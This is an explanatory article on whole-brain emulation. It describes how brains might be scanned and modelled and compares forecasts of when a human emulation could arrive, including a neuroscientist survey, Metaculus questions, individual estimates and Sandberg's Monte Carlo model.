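# Whole-brain emulation before 2100: forecasts, their assumptions and what they mean for AI risk priorities

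## What whole-brain emulation is and what would count as its arrival

Whole-brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology that would scan a brain in very fine detail, build software from the scan, and run it on a computer so that it behaves as the brain would have. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". The word *upload* is more useful if it means only an emulation of one particular person, with that person's memories and character, because an emulation could also be of a generic human brain.

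The standard account of whole-brain emulation still comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop for experts on neuroscience, scanning and computing. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues revisited the subject in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

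Some people who worry about AI are interested in emulation because they hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values, a motive that Zanichelli and colleagues list for the field. Max Schons, one of their co-authors, started from that hope but admits in *Building Brains on a Computer* to being less certain of it now, given how fast AI has moved. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) argues that early signs of emulation are worth watching for even if one doubts it will ever work, because it would bring software intelligence and human skills that anyone could copy, and societies might need decades to adapt. Whether to speed up the arrival of uploads is a separate question from how to prepare in case they come early.

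### From a brain to a running model

Brains compute with neurons, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses ("spikes"). The signals pass across junctions called synapses, and the stronger the synapse, the more one neuron influences the next. Experience changes the synapses and sometimes the wiring itself. This process, called plasticity, is how a brain learns and remembers. A model without plasticity can produce behavior but cannot learn. For example, the disputed "uploaded" fruit fly that the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026 cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

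The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives counts of about 140,000 for an adult fruit fly, 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human. A mouse therefore has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

Emulating any of these takes four steps, and the first is to preserve the brain and scan it. McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024), in *Biostasis*, describe two ways to preserve one. Technicians can lock the proteins in place with chemical fixatives such as formaldehyde, or they can fill the tissue with a kind of antifreeze and cool it to a glassy state without ice. They can also combine the two methods. The law requires that a human be dead before preservation begins. After preservation, technicians usually cut the fixed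 brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope.

Every scanning method that researchers now seriously propose for a whole brain destroys it. Sandberg and Bostrom explain why non-destructive scanning looks so hard. A living brain moves with each heartbeat, by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres in cats. Magnetic resonance imaging is the only non-invasive technique that might work even in principle, but the diffusion of water molecules in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, which is over a thousand times too coarse. The remaining options are speculative devices, such as tiny probes that would gather data inside a living brain. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, count these probes as one of the two most uncertain factors in the technology's future. One design that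 Sandberg and Bostrom discuss would need a fibre network with about 41% of the volume of the blood in the brain, which might well obstruct blood flow.

For the foreseeable future, then, the first human upload would be a copy of someone who has died, possibly long before. Some people are planning for this. In 2018 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve brains for later uploading. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, notes that Nectome still does not offer the service. The plan makes sense only if a brain with no activity still holds its owner's memories. As some evidence that it does, *Structural brain preservation* cites surgery in which doctors cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with long-term memory and personality largely intact.

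The second step is to translate the scan into a model. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images and finds its synapses, and people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and their connections. To run, the model also needs numbers for how readily each neuron fires and how strongly each synapse acts, but electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that sets those numbers. Recordings from living brains can help to estimate them. The recordings might come from the same individual before death or from other members of the species. In the second case, someone has to work out from structure alone what each cell in this brain would do.

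The third step is to run the model. The computer calculates the state of every neuron from moment to moment and, if the model includes plasticity, also updates the synapses.

The last step is to give the model a body, either a robot or a simulated one in a simulated world. Something has to turn light and sound into signals the model can use, and turn its output into movement or speech. Hormones and other signals from the rest of the body may matter too. Sandberg and Bostrom assume the brain and some parts of the body will be enough. A body also lets researchers test the model by putting it and the original animal in the same situation and comparing what they do.

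### Emulation and simulation

The difference between an emulation and a simulation lies in how each gets its results. A simulation imitates some of what a brain does. An emulation does it through the same internal causes. Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Take a system whose state x changes step by step under a rule f, given inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state through a second rule g:

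x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It also emulates the first if a one-to-one translation between the two systems' states makes F the same rule as f. A simulation that isn't an emulation can still produce the right outputs through a clever choice of G.

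Taken strictly, this would rule out emulating a brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of your neighbour would then only have to say something your neighbour might have said, rather than predict their exact words.

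Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Training the model on more diaries would not fix this. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a recording of everything a person sees, hears and does in a lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits. A brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, scattered among some 10^22 possible connections, so many different brains would fit the same recording.

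### Copying without understanding

The central idea of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap is that emulating a brain may not require a theory of how brains produce thought, which nobody has. They argue that an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. If the parts and rules are right, the behaviour of the whole follows, whether or not anyone can explain it. Researchers would still need to know which data matter, and enough about higher-level behaviour to tell whether an emulation works.

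The argument that whole-brain emulation is feasible assumes scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, the particulars make no difference to what happens at larger scales. Computers have this property, so an emulator can reproduce an old computer's bits without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it, because predicting the large eddies requires following the small ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, a model at any practical level of detail will go wrong, and whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

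The roadmap lists eleven levels at which one might model a brain, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala brought to the workshop. From level 4 onward, each level includes what the previous one covers.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
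| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | How proteins join into complexes |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes sit |
| 10 | Single molecules and their random motion |
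| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Further down the table, the rules get simpler and better known, but a model needs vastly more data and computing power. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6, which they thought would require a scan at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations might have to include elements from levels 8 or 9.

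That was an informal vote, and the question is still open. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. This is evidence against models that average over many cells, but it does little to settle whether level 4 or 5 would be enough. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and the candidates include certain proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells. But researchers can test the assumption by emulating a small, well-studied piece of nervous system at several levels and seeing at which one the copy starts to behave like the original.

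### Four events that a forecast may date

"When will we have whole-brain emulation?" can mean at least four things. The first, a *brain-sized simulation*, has already happened, but size is a poor guide to how close anyone is to an emulation. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. The wiring was random, and by the figures in Sandberg and Bostrom, one second of brain time took 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time. Schons explains that this wasn't an emulation either, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

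The second event is the arrival of a *generic emulation*, which works like a human brain but doesn't copy any particular person's. In the roadmap's terms, it shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species and can learn whatever a member can learn. Researchers could build one from data on many people. It might learn a language or a trade, but it would have no memories of an earlier life.

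A model can be called an "emulation" without achieving even this much. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as one with nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types and activity on the timescale of spikes. They warn in their full report that a model can meet this minimum without being accurate. Their summary of the criteria does not mention plasticity, so a laboratory could truthfully announce a human whole-brain emulation in this sense that learns nothing. The meaning of "whole" is also unsettled, since the threshold is 90% of the neurons in the full report and 95% in the web summary.

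An *upload* comes third. Sandberg and Bostrom require it to be more like the original brain than like any other brain, and to keep most of the person's memories and skills. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists, sets a higher bar by requiring the copy's responses to be "indistinguishable" from those of the original brain. It asked for the year by which such an emulation of at least one member of a species will have existed, so a single success would count, at any price. The roadmap leaves aside whether an upload would be conscious or would be the same person, and a forecast about behaviour can do the same.

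The fourth event is an *upload cheap enough to matter economically*. Sandberg puts the threshold at roughly $1 million per emulation, where emulations begin to compete with human workers. He uses his model to date the first emulation that runs in real time, which would come earlier, and allows for a project that spends up to $1 billion on computing.

A forecaster with one consistent set of beliefs could give four different dates, as in this invented example, depending on what counts as arrival. The forecaster's date for a computer simulating as many neurons as a human brain has is 2005. The date for a generic emulation is 2065, because by then neuroscientists will know how typical human cells behave. The date for an upload is 2080, because recovering one person's memories from dead tissue takes a better scan and a better understanding of how synapses store them. If the first upload needs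 a billion-dollar computer and the price halves every two years, an upload will run on a million-dollar computer in 2100, after ten halvings.

A single forecaster could hold all of these dates at once, though they span 95 years. The gaps between them can also change. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, computers may be so cheap by the time it is overcome that the first upload costs less than a million dollars to run, which would make the third and fourth dates the same. A forecaster who expects this could predict a later first upload than a rival does, but an earlier economic upheaval.

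## What neuroscientists and forecasting communities predict

Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to the 2200s. In the largest survey of expert opinion, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues polled 312 neuroscientists, whose median date for a 50% chance of a human emulation was 2125. The corresponding date among users of the forecasting site Metaculus is about fifty years earlier. Much of the gap arises because the two groups answered different questions, but some of it reflects disagreement about how fast neuroscience will progress.

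### Who answered the neuroscientist survey

The survey was mainly about how brains store long-term memories, and the questions on emulation came near the end. Between August and October 2024 the researchers emailed two groups. The "engram experts" had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other group had work listed in the 2022 to 2024 programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

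| Group | Emails that arrived | Replies | Response rate | Finished the survey | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 | $20 |

Nine out of ten respondents therefore came from COSYNE. Only 230 people answered every required question, so the dates may be based on well under 312 answers.

More than 92% of the people invited by email didn't reply. The invitation described the survey only as one about the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for uploading replied at a higher rate and skewed the results. Money also seems to have mattered more than enthusiasm. The researchers initially offered no payment to a tenth of the COSYNE group, got far fewer replies from them, and then decided to pay everyone.

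The researchers have a stake in the subject. In the preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose a grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association. One of the researchers, Emil Kendziorra, sits on CryoDAO's board and runs Tomorrow Biostasis, which sells brain preservation. Another, Andrew McKenzie, works for the non-profit Oregon Brain Preservation. These ties matter more for the questions about memory than for the dates, and all the answers are public, so others can check the analysis.

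### What the survey implies for "before 2100"

Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one roundworm, one mouse and one human. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

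Because the survey required the copy's responses to be indistinguishable from the original's, these dates are not for a generic emulation.

Linear interpolation between the estimates for 2075 and 2125 gives a 30% chance of a human emulation by 2100. Assuming a constant yearly chance between those dates gives 33%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

The rounding matters more, because respondents had to choose from a list that went up in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Someone who expected 2112 and someone who expected 2135 would both have picked 2125. If we allow for rounding in both directions, the chance by 2100 could be from about 24% to 40%.

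Each confidence level also has its own median. The respondent with the median answer for 10% confidence may not be the one with the median answer for 50%, so perhaps no respondent held the exact view in the table.

Many respondents also seem to have taken it for granted that emulation is possible when they estimated dates. Another question asked for the chance that an emulation could, even in theory, reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour if it were built from a complete structural map of the animal's brain and detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells. The median answer was 62%. But the median of 2200 in the last column means that at least half were 90% confident of a human emulation by that year. Anyone who is 90% sure that emulation will happen should be at least 90% sure that it is possible, so the median for this ideal case should have been 90% or more.

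Some respondents may have had other methods in mind. A simpler explanation is that many of them predicted when emulation would come if it is possible. In that case 30% is too high, and multiplying it by 62% gives about 19%. However, only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of a human emulation ever being achievable below 10%.

The forecast gaps between species also don't track the differences in neuron count. Respondents allowed 20 years to get from a roundworm to a mouse, which has about 230,000 times as many neurons, but 60 years to get from a mouse to a human, which has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. The researchers have yet to analyse the hundreds of written comments that might explain this. One plausible reason is that neuroscientists can record from and dissect as many mice as they need, but can't do the same with people.

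### Where the respondents think memories are

An upload needs the original person's memories, so when uploading becomes possible depends on where the brain stores them and whether a scan can capture them. A 2016 review reported a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in particular groups of synapses. Many survey respondents dissented, but 70.5% held roughly that view, agreeing that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details.

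They didn't agree on how fine a scan would have to be. Most thought that reading out a memory would require at least some information about the types and positions of individual biomolecules, which a plain wiring diagram would not include. Most also thought that the scan could ignore anything at the atomic scale or below. No clear cut-off emerged between individual molecules and structures about 500 nanometres across. The view that molecular information is needed fits with the 70.5% if a synapse's strength depends on which proteins it contains, because a scan would then have to record the proteins to measure the strength.

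The survey also bears on whether people who are already dead could be uploaded, because it asked about brains with no recordings from life. The median estimate was a 40% chance that an emulation of a well-preserved brain could in theory reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour if the only recordings came from other members of its species, compared with 62% if they came from the same brain.

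The word "typical" is misleading here, though. On an easier question, whether a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, the median was 41%, but most answers clustered around 10% and 75%. That median was also almost the same as the one for a full emulation, which is strange because an emulation needs far more information than decoding *some* memories. Respondents may have assumed that structure either holds the memories or doesn't. In the comments, some called their own answers "wild speculation".

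In *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, McKenzie takes the low answers to mean that those respondents think structure alone is not enough and that one would also have to record each brain's activity. He thinks this view is very unlikely to be right, because memories survive cardiac arrest and last for years, so they must have a stable physical form. This is a good argument that the tissue contains the information, but a weaker one that anyone will be able to read it, since the relevant differences could be too small to scan or too hard to interpret.

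The specialists' answers in the survey don't settle the dispute. The engram experts were more pessimistic than the COSYNE group about decoding memories, with a median of 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be chance. Self-rated expertise in memory, preservation or neural modelling made no significant difference. Respondents also tended to expect their colleagues to answer as they did, which suggests that many neuroscientists don't realise how divided their field is.

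### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines probability forecasts, which anyone can submit. In October 2025, 173 people had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and the median was November 2073. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from January 2042 to 2207. By 17 November 2025, the median had moved to March 2073, with the same number of forecasters. If the probability rises in a straight line from 50% at the median to 75% in 2207, the chance of a human emulation before 2100 is roughly 55%, nearly twice what the neuroscientists' answers imply.

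There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this number. Metaculus rewards accuracy, but this question can stay open until 2300, so most forecasters will never find out whether a late date was right. The title also includes nothing about memories or personality, and forecasters who read it as including a generic emulation would reasonably give an earlier date than the neuroscientists did.

The forecasters don't seem to expect cheap digital workers. In November 2025, the median estimate for the cost of running the first emulation for one subjective hour was $7,620, though only 41 people had answered. On another question, *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), 52 forecasters gave a median estimate of 82,500 for the largest number of people who would be uploaded in any five-year period.

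In October 2025, 434 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance on *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016). The rules require a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human, based on a simulation of the connectome, before any other digital system matches most or all core human cognitive abilities. If neither such an emulation nor such a system exists by January 1, 2060, the question resolves as ambiguous. The 1% is therefore conditional on at least one of them arriving by then, and is compatible with a high chance of emulation later in the century. The median date for a full emulation is 13 years after the deadline.

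A similar question is whether uploading will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do and is not copied from a brain. The forecast, from 88 people, was also 1%.

Another Metaculus question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), has a more surprising forecast. In November 2025 its 76 forecasters put the chance at 1%, whereas the crowd on the date question gave a 25% chance of a full emulation before 2042. The two forecasts are consistent only if AGI arrives before 2037 in nearly all the futures with such an early emulation, or if forecasters think an emulation could exist without counting as an upload. The forecasts may also come from two different groups of people who disagree.

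*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probability was 15% for a brain simulation and 50% for a machine learning system such as a large language model. The median probability that no such system would ever exist was 20%. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, at 88% compared with 70% for machine learning systems, but expected them to take much longer to build.

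Someone could give 1% on Metaculus and 15% here without contradiction if they believe that AGI will come first and may well have no experiences. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

### Estimates by individuals

The earliest of the detailed estimates comes from Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, in the next three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, costing about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s, costing tens of billions.

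He calls these figures optimistic and gives them wide margins of error. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and a mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer. Counted from 2048, that delay would put a human emulation between 2068 and 2098. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. He considers a faithful copy of a particular person even more speculative.

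In May 2026 an article from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, likewise described human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The article was about the same report, which an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote, so it is not independent support for that estimate.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a vaguer date. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which emulations are cheap enough to replace humans in almost all jobs. When John Horgan asked him about the book in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said this would require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and models of how every type of brain cell processes signals. He said all three would probably be good enough "within roughly a century", which from 2016 means by about 2116.

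Hanson's argument for writing the book didn't depend on this date, because he thought a scenario deserved a book if it had at least a 1% chance of happening. According to the Foresight Institute's *What if cheap emulations* (2023), a summary of a later talk, Hanson suggested that the age of emulations could begin "in the next century", which might mean within a hundred years or after 2100.

Some neuroscientists think even this is too soon. One would be "shocked" if uploading worked within 100 years but thinks it might in 200, according to an article that Slashdot excerpted as *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*.

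A survey that William Bainbridge reported in 2005 asked about something broader than emulation, though it is often cited as an emulation forecast. Its 26 respondents had contributed to a series of reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, they gave a median of 2085 for the year when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. An AI that works nothing like a brain might count as such a machine, and the knowledge could exist before anyone builds one. The survey is mostly of historical interest because it was small and few of its respondents worked on AI.

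### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | What it dates | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | A generic human emulation, if small-brain emulation succeeds | Late 2040s |
| Metaculus, 2025 | A human brain "successfully emulated in full" | 2073 |
| Bainbridge, in AI Impacts, 2005 | The ability to build a machine equivalent to a brain | 2085 |
| Hanson, in Horgan, 2016 | The technologies for emulations that can replace most workers | By about 2116 |
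| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 answers | A copy that behaves indistinguishably from the original brain | 2125 |

Differences in what Schons and the neuroscientists assume and what they are predicting could explain most of the gap of more than 75 years between them. Schons's date assumes success with smaller brains and ample money. His own allowance for delay moves it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Adding a few more decades to get from a generic emulation to one with a particular person's memories would bring it close to 2125. Sandberg's 2014 model, which also assumes that emulation is possible, has a median between those of Schons and Metaculus.

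Schons and the neuroscientists seem to disagree about small brains. Schons expects a fruit fly or zebrafish emulation by about 2034, while the neuroscientists gave only even odds of a roundworm emulation by 2045, although a roundworm's nervous system is far smaller. Different standards may explain part of the gap, since an "accurate" model can fall well short of one that is indistinguishable from the original.

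The roundworm is also harder to emulate than it looks. Schons explains that its head swings so fast, and its body bends into so many shapes, that the best recordings capture less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. Still, if nobody has convincingly emulated a fly or zebrafish by the mid-2030s, that will be strong evidence against his later dates as well.

Forecasts probably also depend on who is asked. Schons based his estimates on a year of research and conversations with more than 50 researchers, many of them building the relevant tools. Tool builders know best how quickly the tools are improving, but they are unlikely to have chosen work they consider hopeless. The neuroscientists in the survey had less at stake, and most of them had probably thought less about emulation.

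Opinion seems to vary even between cities. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on digital brains, reports that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" at the mention of whole-brain emulation, while people in Boston look suspicious. Jeffrey Brown, another MIT student, says scientists have no agreed standard for when an emulation is good enough, which is another reason for their predicted dates to differ.

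The forecasts also differ in what they assume about AI. The date question that the neuroscientists answered didn't mention AI. They replied in 2024 and the Metaculus readings are from 2025, so neither reflects advances in AI since then. Schons considered AI but doubts it will speed things up enormously, because the slowest steps involve handling physical tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that point. But its author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and thinks a superintelligent AI might then produce a human emulation in little more than a year. If that is right, the first human emulation could come in the 2030s, decades before the Metaculus median.

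## Sandberg's model of the arrival date

Surveys usually collect people's dates without the reasoning behind them. In 2014 Sandberg instead calculated a date from the factors it depends on, using a Monte Carlo model. The model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this 100,000 times to show how widely the results vary. The median date for the first human emulation was 2064, excluding runs in which emulation never arrives. A different assumption about computing moves the median to 2115.

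### What goes into each run

Each run produces three dates: when a project can afford a fast enough computer, when someone can scan a whole human brain, and when neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three.

The hardware date depends on how much detail an emulation needs, how much the project can spend and how cheap computing has become. Sandberg draws the level of detail at random from the eleven-level scale in the 2008 roadmap. The draws centre on roughly level 5, which tracks currents and voltages in neurons, and typically vary by about one level. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that level 4 requires 10^18 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), level 5 requires 10^22 and level 6 requires 10^25.

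The budget covers only computing and lies between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.

Sandberg projected the price of computing from historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. In each run, he drew a random sample of the data and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, as computing per dollar might eventually do because of physical limits. In the median curve, a dollar in 2100 buys 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), but the 90% range runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46.

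In Sandberg's model, scanning and neuroscience start at the same time, at some point in the 30 years after 2014, when research moves from small samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten years, because Sandberg treats it as an engineering problem with a timescale like that of sequencing the human genome. He gives neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years because nobody knows what kind of problem it will be. Researchers will learn which past projects it resembles too late for the comparison to help with forecasting.

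### One run by hand

In an invented example, one run draws level 5, which needs 10^22 FLOP/s, and a budget of $100 million. Each dollar therefore has to buy 10^14 FLOP/s, which this run's computing curve reaches in 2058. Serious scanning research starts in 2026 and succeeds after 13 years, in 2039. Neuroscience takes 41 years from the same start, until 2067.

arrival = latest of (2058, 2039, 2067) = 2067

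To see which inputs matter, suppose that computing per dollar grows tenfold every 4.5 years around these dates, which is within the range of 3.7 to 6.4 years that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated from past trends. If emulation requires level 6, it needs 1,000 times as much computing, which pushes the hardware date back 13.5 years to about 2072 and delays arrival too. If level 4 is enough, the hardware is ready by 2040, but emulation still can't arrive until the neuroscience is ready in 2067.

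The budget matters less, because the largest budget in the model is only 1,000 times the smallest, while level 6 needs ten million times as much computing as level 4. Raising this run's budget from $100 million to $1 billion would bring the hardware date forward by only 4.5 years and would not change the arrival date.

### The results, and how far they depend on computing

Emulation arrives in 80% of the runs. Among those, a quarter of the dates fall before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040. In the other 20% of runs, computing levels off before the project can afford a fast enough machine.

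In some runs of the model, emulation arrives early even though it needs a lot of computing, because of a fast research programme, a large budget or luck with hardware. High computing requirements are more common in runs where emulation arrives late.

When Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve for computing with a plain exponential, emulation arrived about 50 years later, even though an exponential never levels off. The median moved to 2115 and the lower quartile to 2101, so the chance of arrival before 2100 fell from over 75% to under 25%. In the data, computing improved unusually fast after 2000. An S-curve can follow that speed-up before it flattens, whereas a single exponential has to fit the whole history and so grows more slowly.

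Sandberg also tried an older data set, which Nordhaus published in 2001. In 51% of these runs emulation never arrives, because the hardware never becomes good enough. The median curve has roughly a trillion times less computing per dollar in 2100 than in the main version. The median arrival date is still earlier, 2059 instead of 2064, but only because it leaves out the many runs in which slow hardware prevents emulation.

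Using other data and curves drastically changes the model's conclusions about this century, although Sandberg says that they "do not change the conclusions drastically".

Hanson objected to the ceiling itself in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a blog post about an earlier version of the model that used the Nordhaus data. He could believe that computing prices would fall more slowly, but thought it "crazy implausible" that they would soon stop falling forever while still far above the cost of a biological brain. One reply is that emulating a brain might always cost more than running a biological one, because the emulator has to calculate what the brain's molecules do. That makes a permanent ceiling conceivable, but gives no reason to expect one as early as the curves Hanson saw, which were already flattening by about 2040.

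Hanson also complained that project budgets never grow in the model, as if economic growth were about to stop. He is right, but letting them grow would make little difference to most dates. If budgets grew by 3% a year, they would be about 4.4 times as large after 50 years, which would bring the hardware date in the invented run forward by three years. Budget growth would matter more in runs where computing levels off just short of what an emulation needs.

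### Counting the runs that fail

All the dates above count only the runs in which emulation arrives. If 20% of runs never succeed, only 40% of all runs have succeeded by 2064. Half of all runs have succeeded by about 2072, assuming that arrivals are spread evenly between 2064 and 2080. With the Nordhaus data, most runs fail, so there is no date by which half have succeeded.

| Computing trend | Median, if emulation arrives | Runs that never succeed | Chance before 2100, if it arrives | Chance before 2100, all runs |
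|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 20% | Over 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Levels off, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 51% | Over 75% | 37% to 49% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | None | Under 25% | Under 25% |

Counting the failed runs also increases how often hardware seems to hold emulation back. In the main version, hardware arrives last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the Nordhaus data, hardware is last in only 32%. These shares must exclude failed runs, because 51% of the Nordhaus runs fail for lack of hardware. With failures included, hardware is the final obstacle in about 65% of all runs in the main version and 67% with the Nordhaus data, so the two versions nearly agree.

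Even the figures in the last column of the table hold only if computers can reproduce what brains do, scans can capture what matters and someone eventually learns to interpret them. Sandberg thinks nobody can estimate how likely this is. A rough substitute is the neuroscientists' median estimate of 62% that an emulation built from ideal data could work in theory. Multiplying the column by 62% gives a chance of emulation before 2100 of 37% to 50% in the main version, 23% to 30% with the Nordhaus data, and under 16% with the exponential. The same adjustment to the neuroscientists' own dates gave about 19%.

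### Overshoot and warning

Overshoot is the spare computing power available when emulation first works. Sandberg measures it by how many emulations $1 million of computing could run in real time at that moment.

In the invented run, computing becomes 100 times cheaper between 2058, when the project could first afford the hardware, and 2067, when the neuroscience is ready. By then $1 million buys 10^22 FLOP/s, enough for one emulation. If the neuroscience had taken another 18 years, $1 million would have bought enough for 10,000. The owner could also run fewer copies faster, if the work of emulating a brain can be divided among enough processors.

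If hardware arrives last, there is no overshoot. The first emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion to run, and society can adapt while the price falls. There would also be years of warning, because smaller brains need less computing, and a convincing mouse emulation would show that a human one mainly required cheaper computers. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse emulation needs about 0.1% of the computing of a human one and would become affordable 11 to 19 years earlier. A cat emulation would come about six to ten years before a human one.

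If neuroscience arrives last, the necessary computers and scanners will already exist. People may have stopped paying attention after decades without visible progress when a breakthrough makes thousands of emulations affordable at once. The breakthrough would presumably work on mice before humans, which might still give some warning, but probably much less. If scanning arrives last, a handful of scanned people could become the templates for a very large number of copies.

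In the most tightly clustered half of Sandberg's results, the overshoot is below 1,000 emulations per $1 million. It reaches several billion in the top quarter and 10^16 in the top tenth, which is more than a million copies of a mind for every person alive. Sandberg is unsure how plausible these extremes are, and there are good reasons to disregard them. At the top of the model's 90% range for 2100, a dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions per second, hundreds of times the theoretical maximum that Sandberg cites for a kilogram of matter. And if each emulation used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, 10^16 of them would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An overshoot of a few thousand requires only that hardware keep improving for a decade or two while neuroscience catches up.

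Energy could also delay the first emulations. When Sandberg projected the energy efficiency of computers, in most runs an emulation needed far more power than a living brain uses, and in some it needed more than the world's electricity production. The model leaves out the cost of that power, so its hardware dates may be too early in those runs.

### How well the model holds up

Sandberg describes the inputs as largely "the author's own guesses" and recommends treating the predictions with great skepticism. Writing the guesses down lets others replace them, and as of 2026 several need replacing.

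The starting date is one of them. Twelve of the 30 years in Sandberg's window have passed, and nobody has begun scanning on the scale of a human brain. If every year in the window was equally likely, ruling out those 12 moves the average start from 2029 to 2035. The median arrival date would move by less, because in many runs hardware arrives last.

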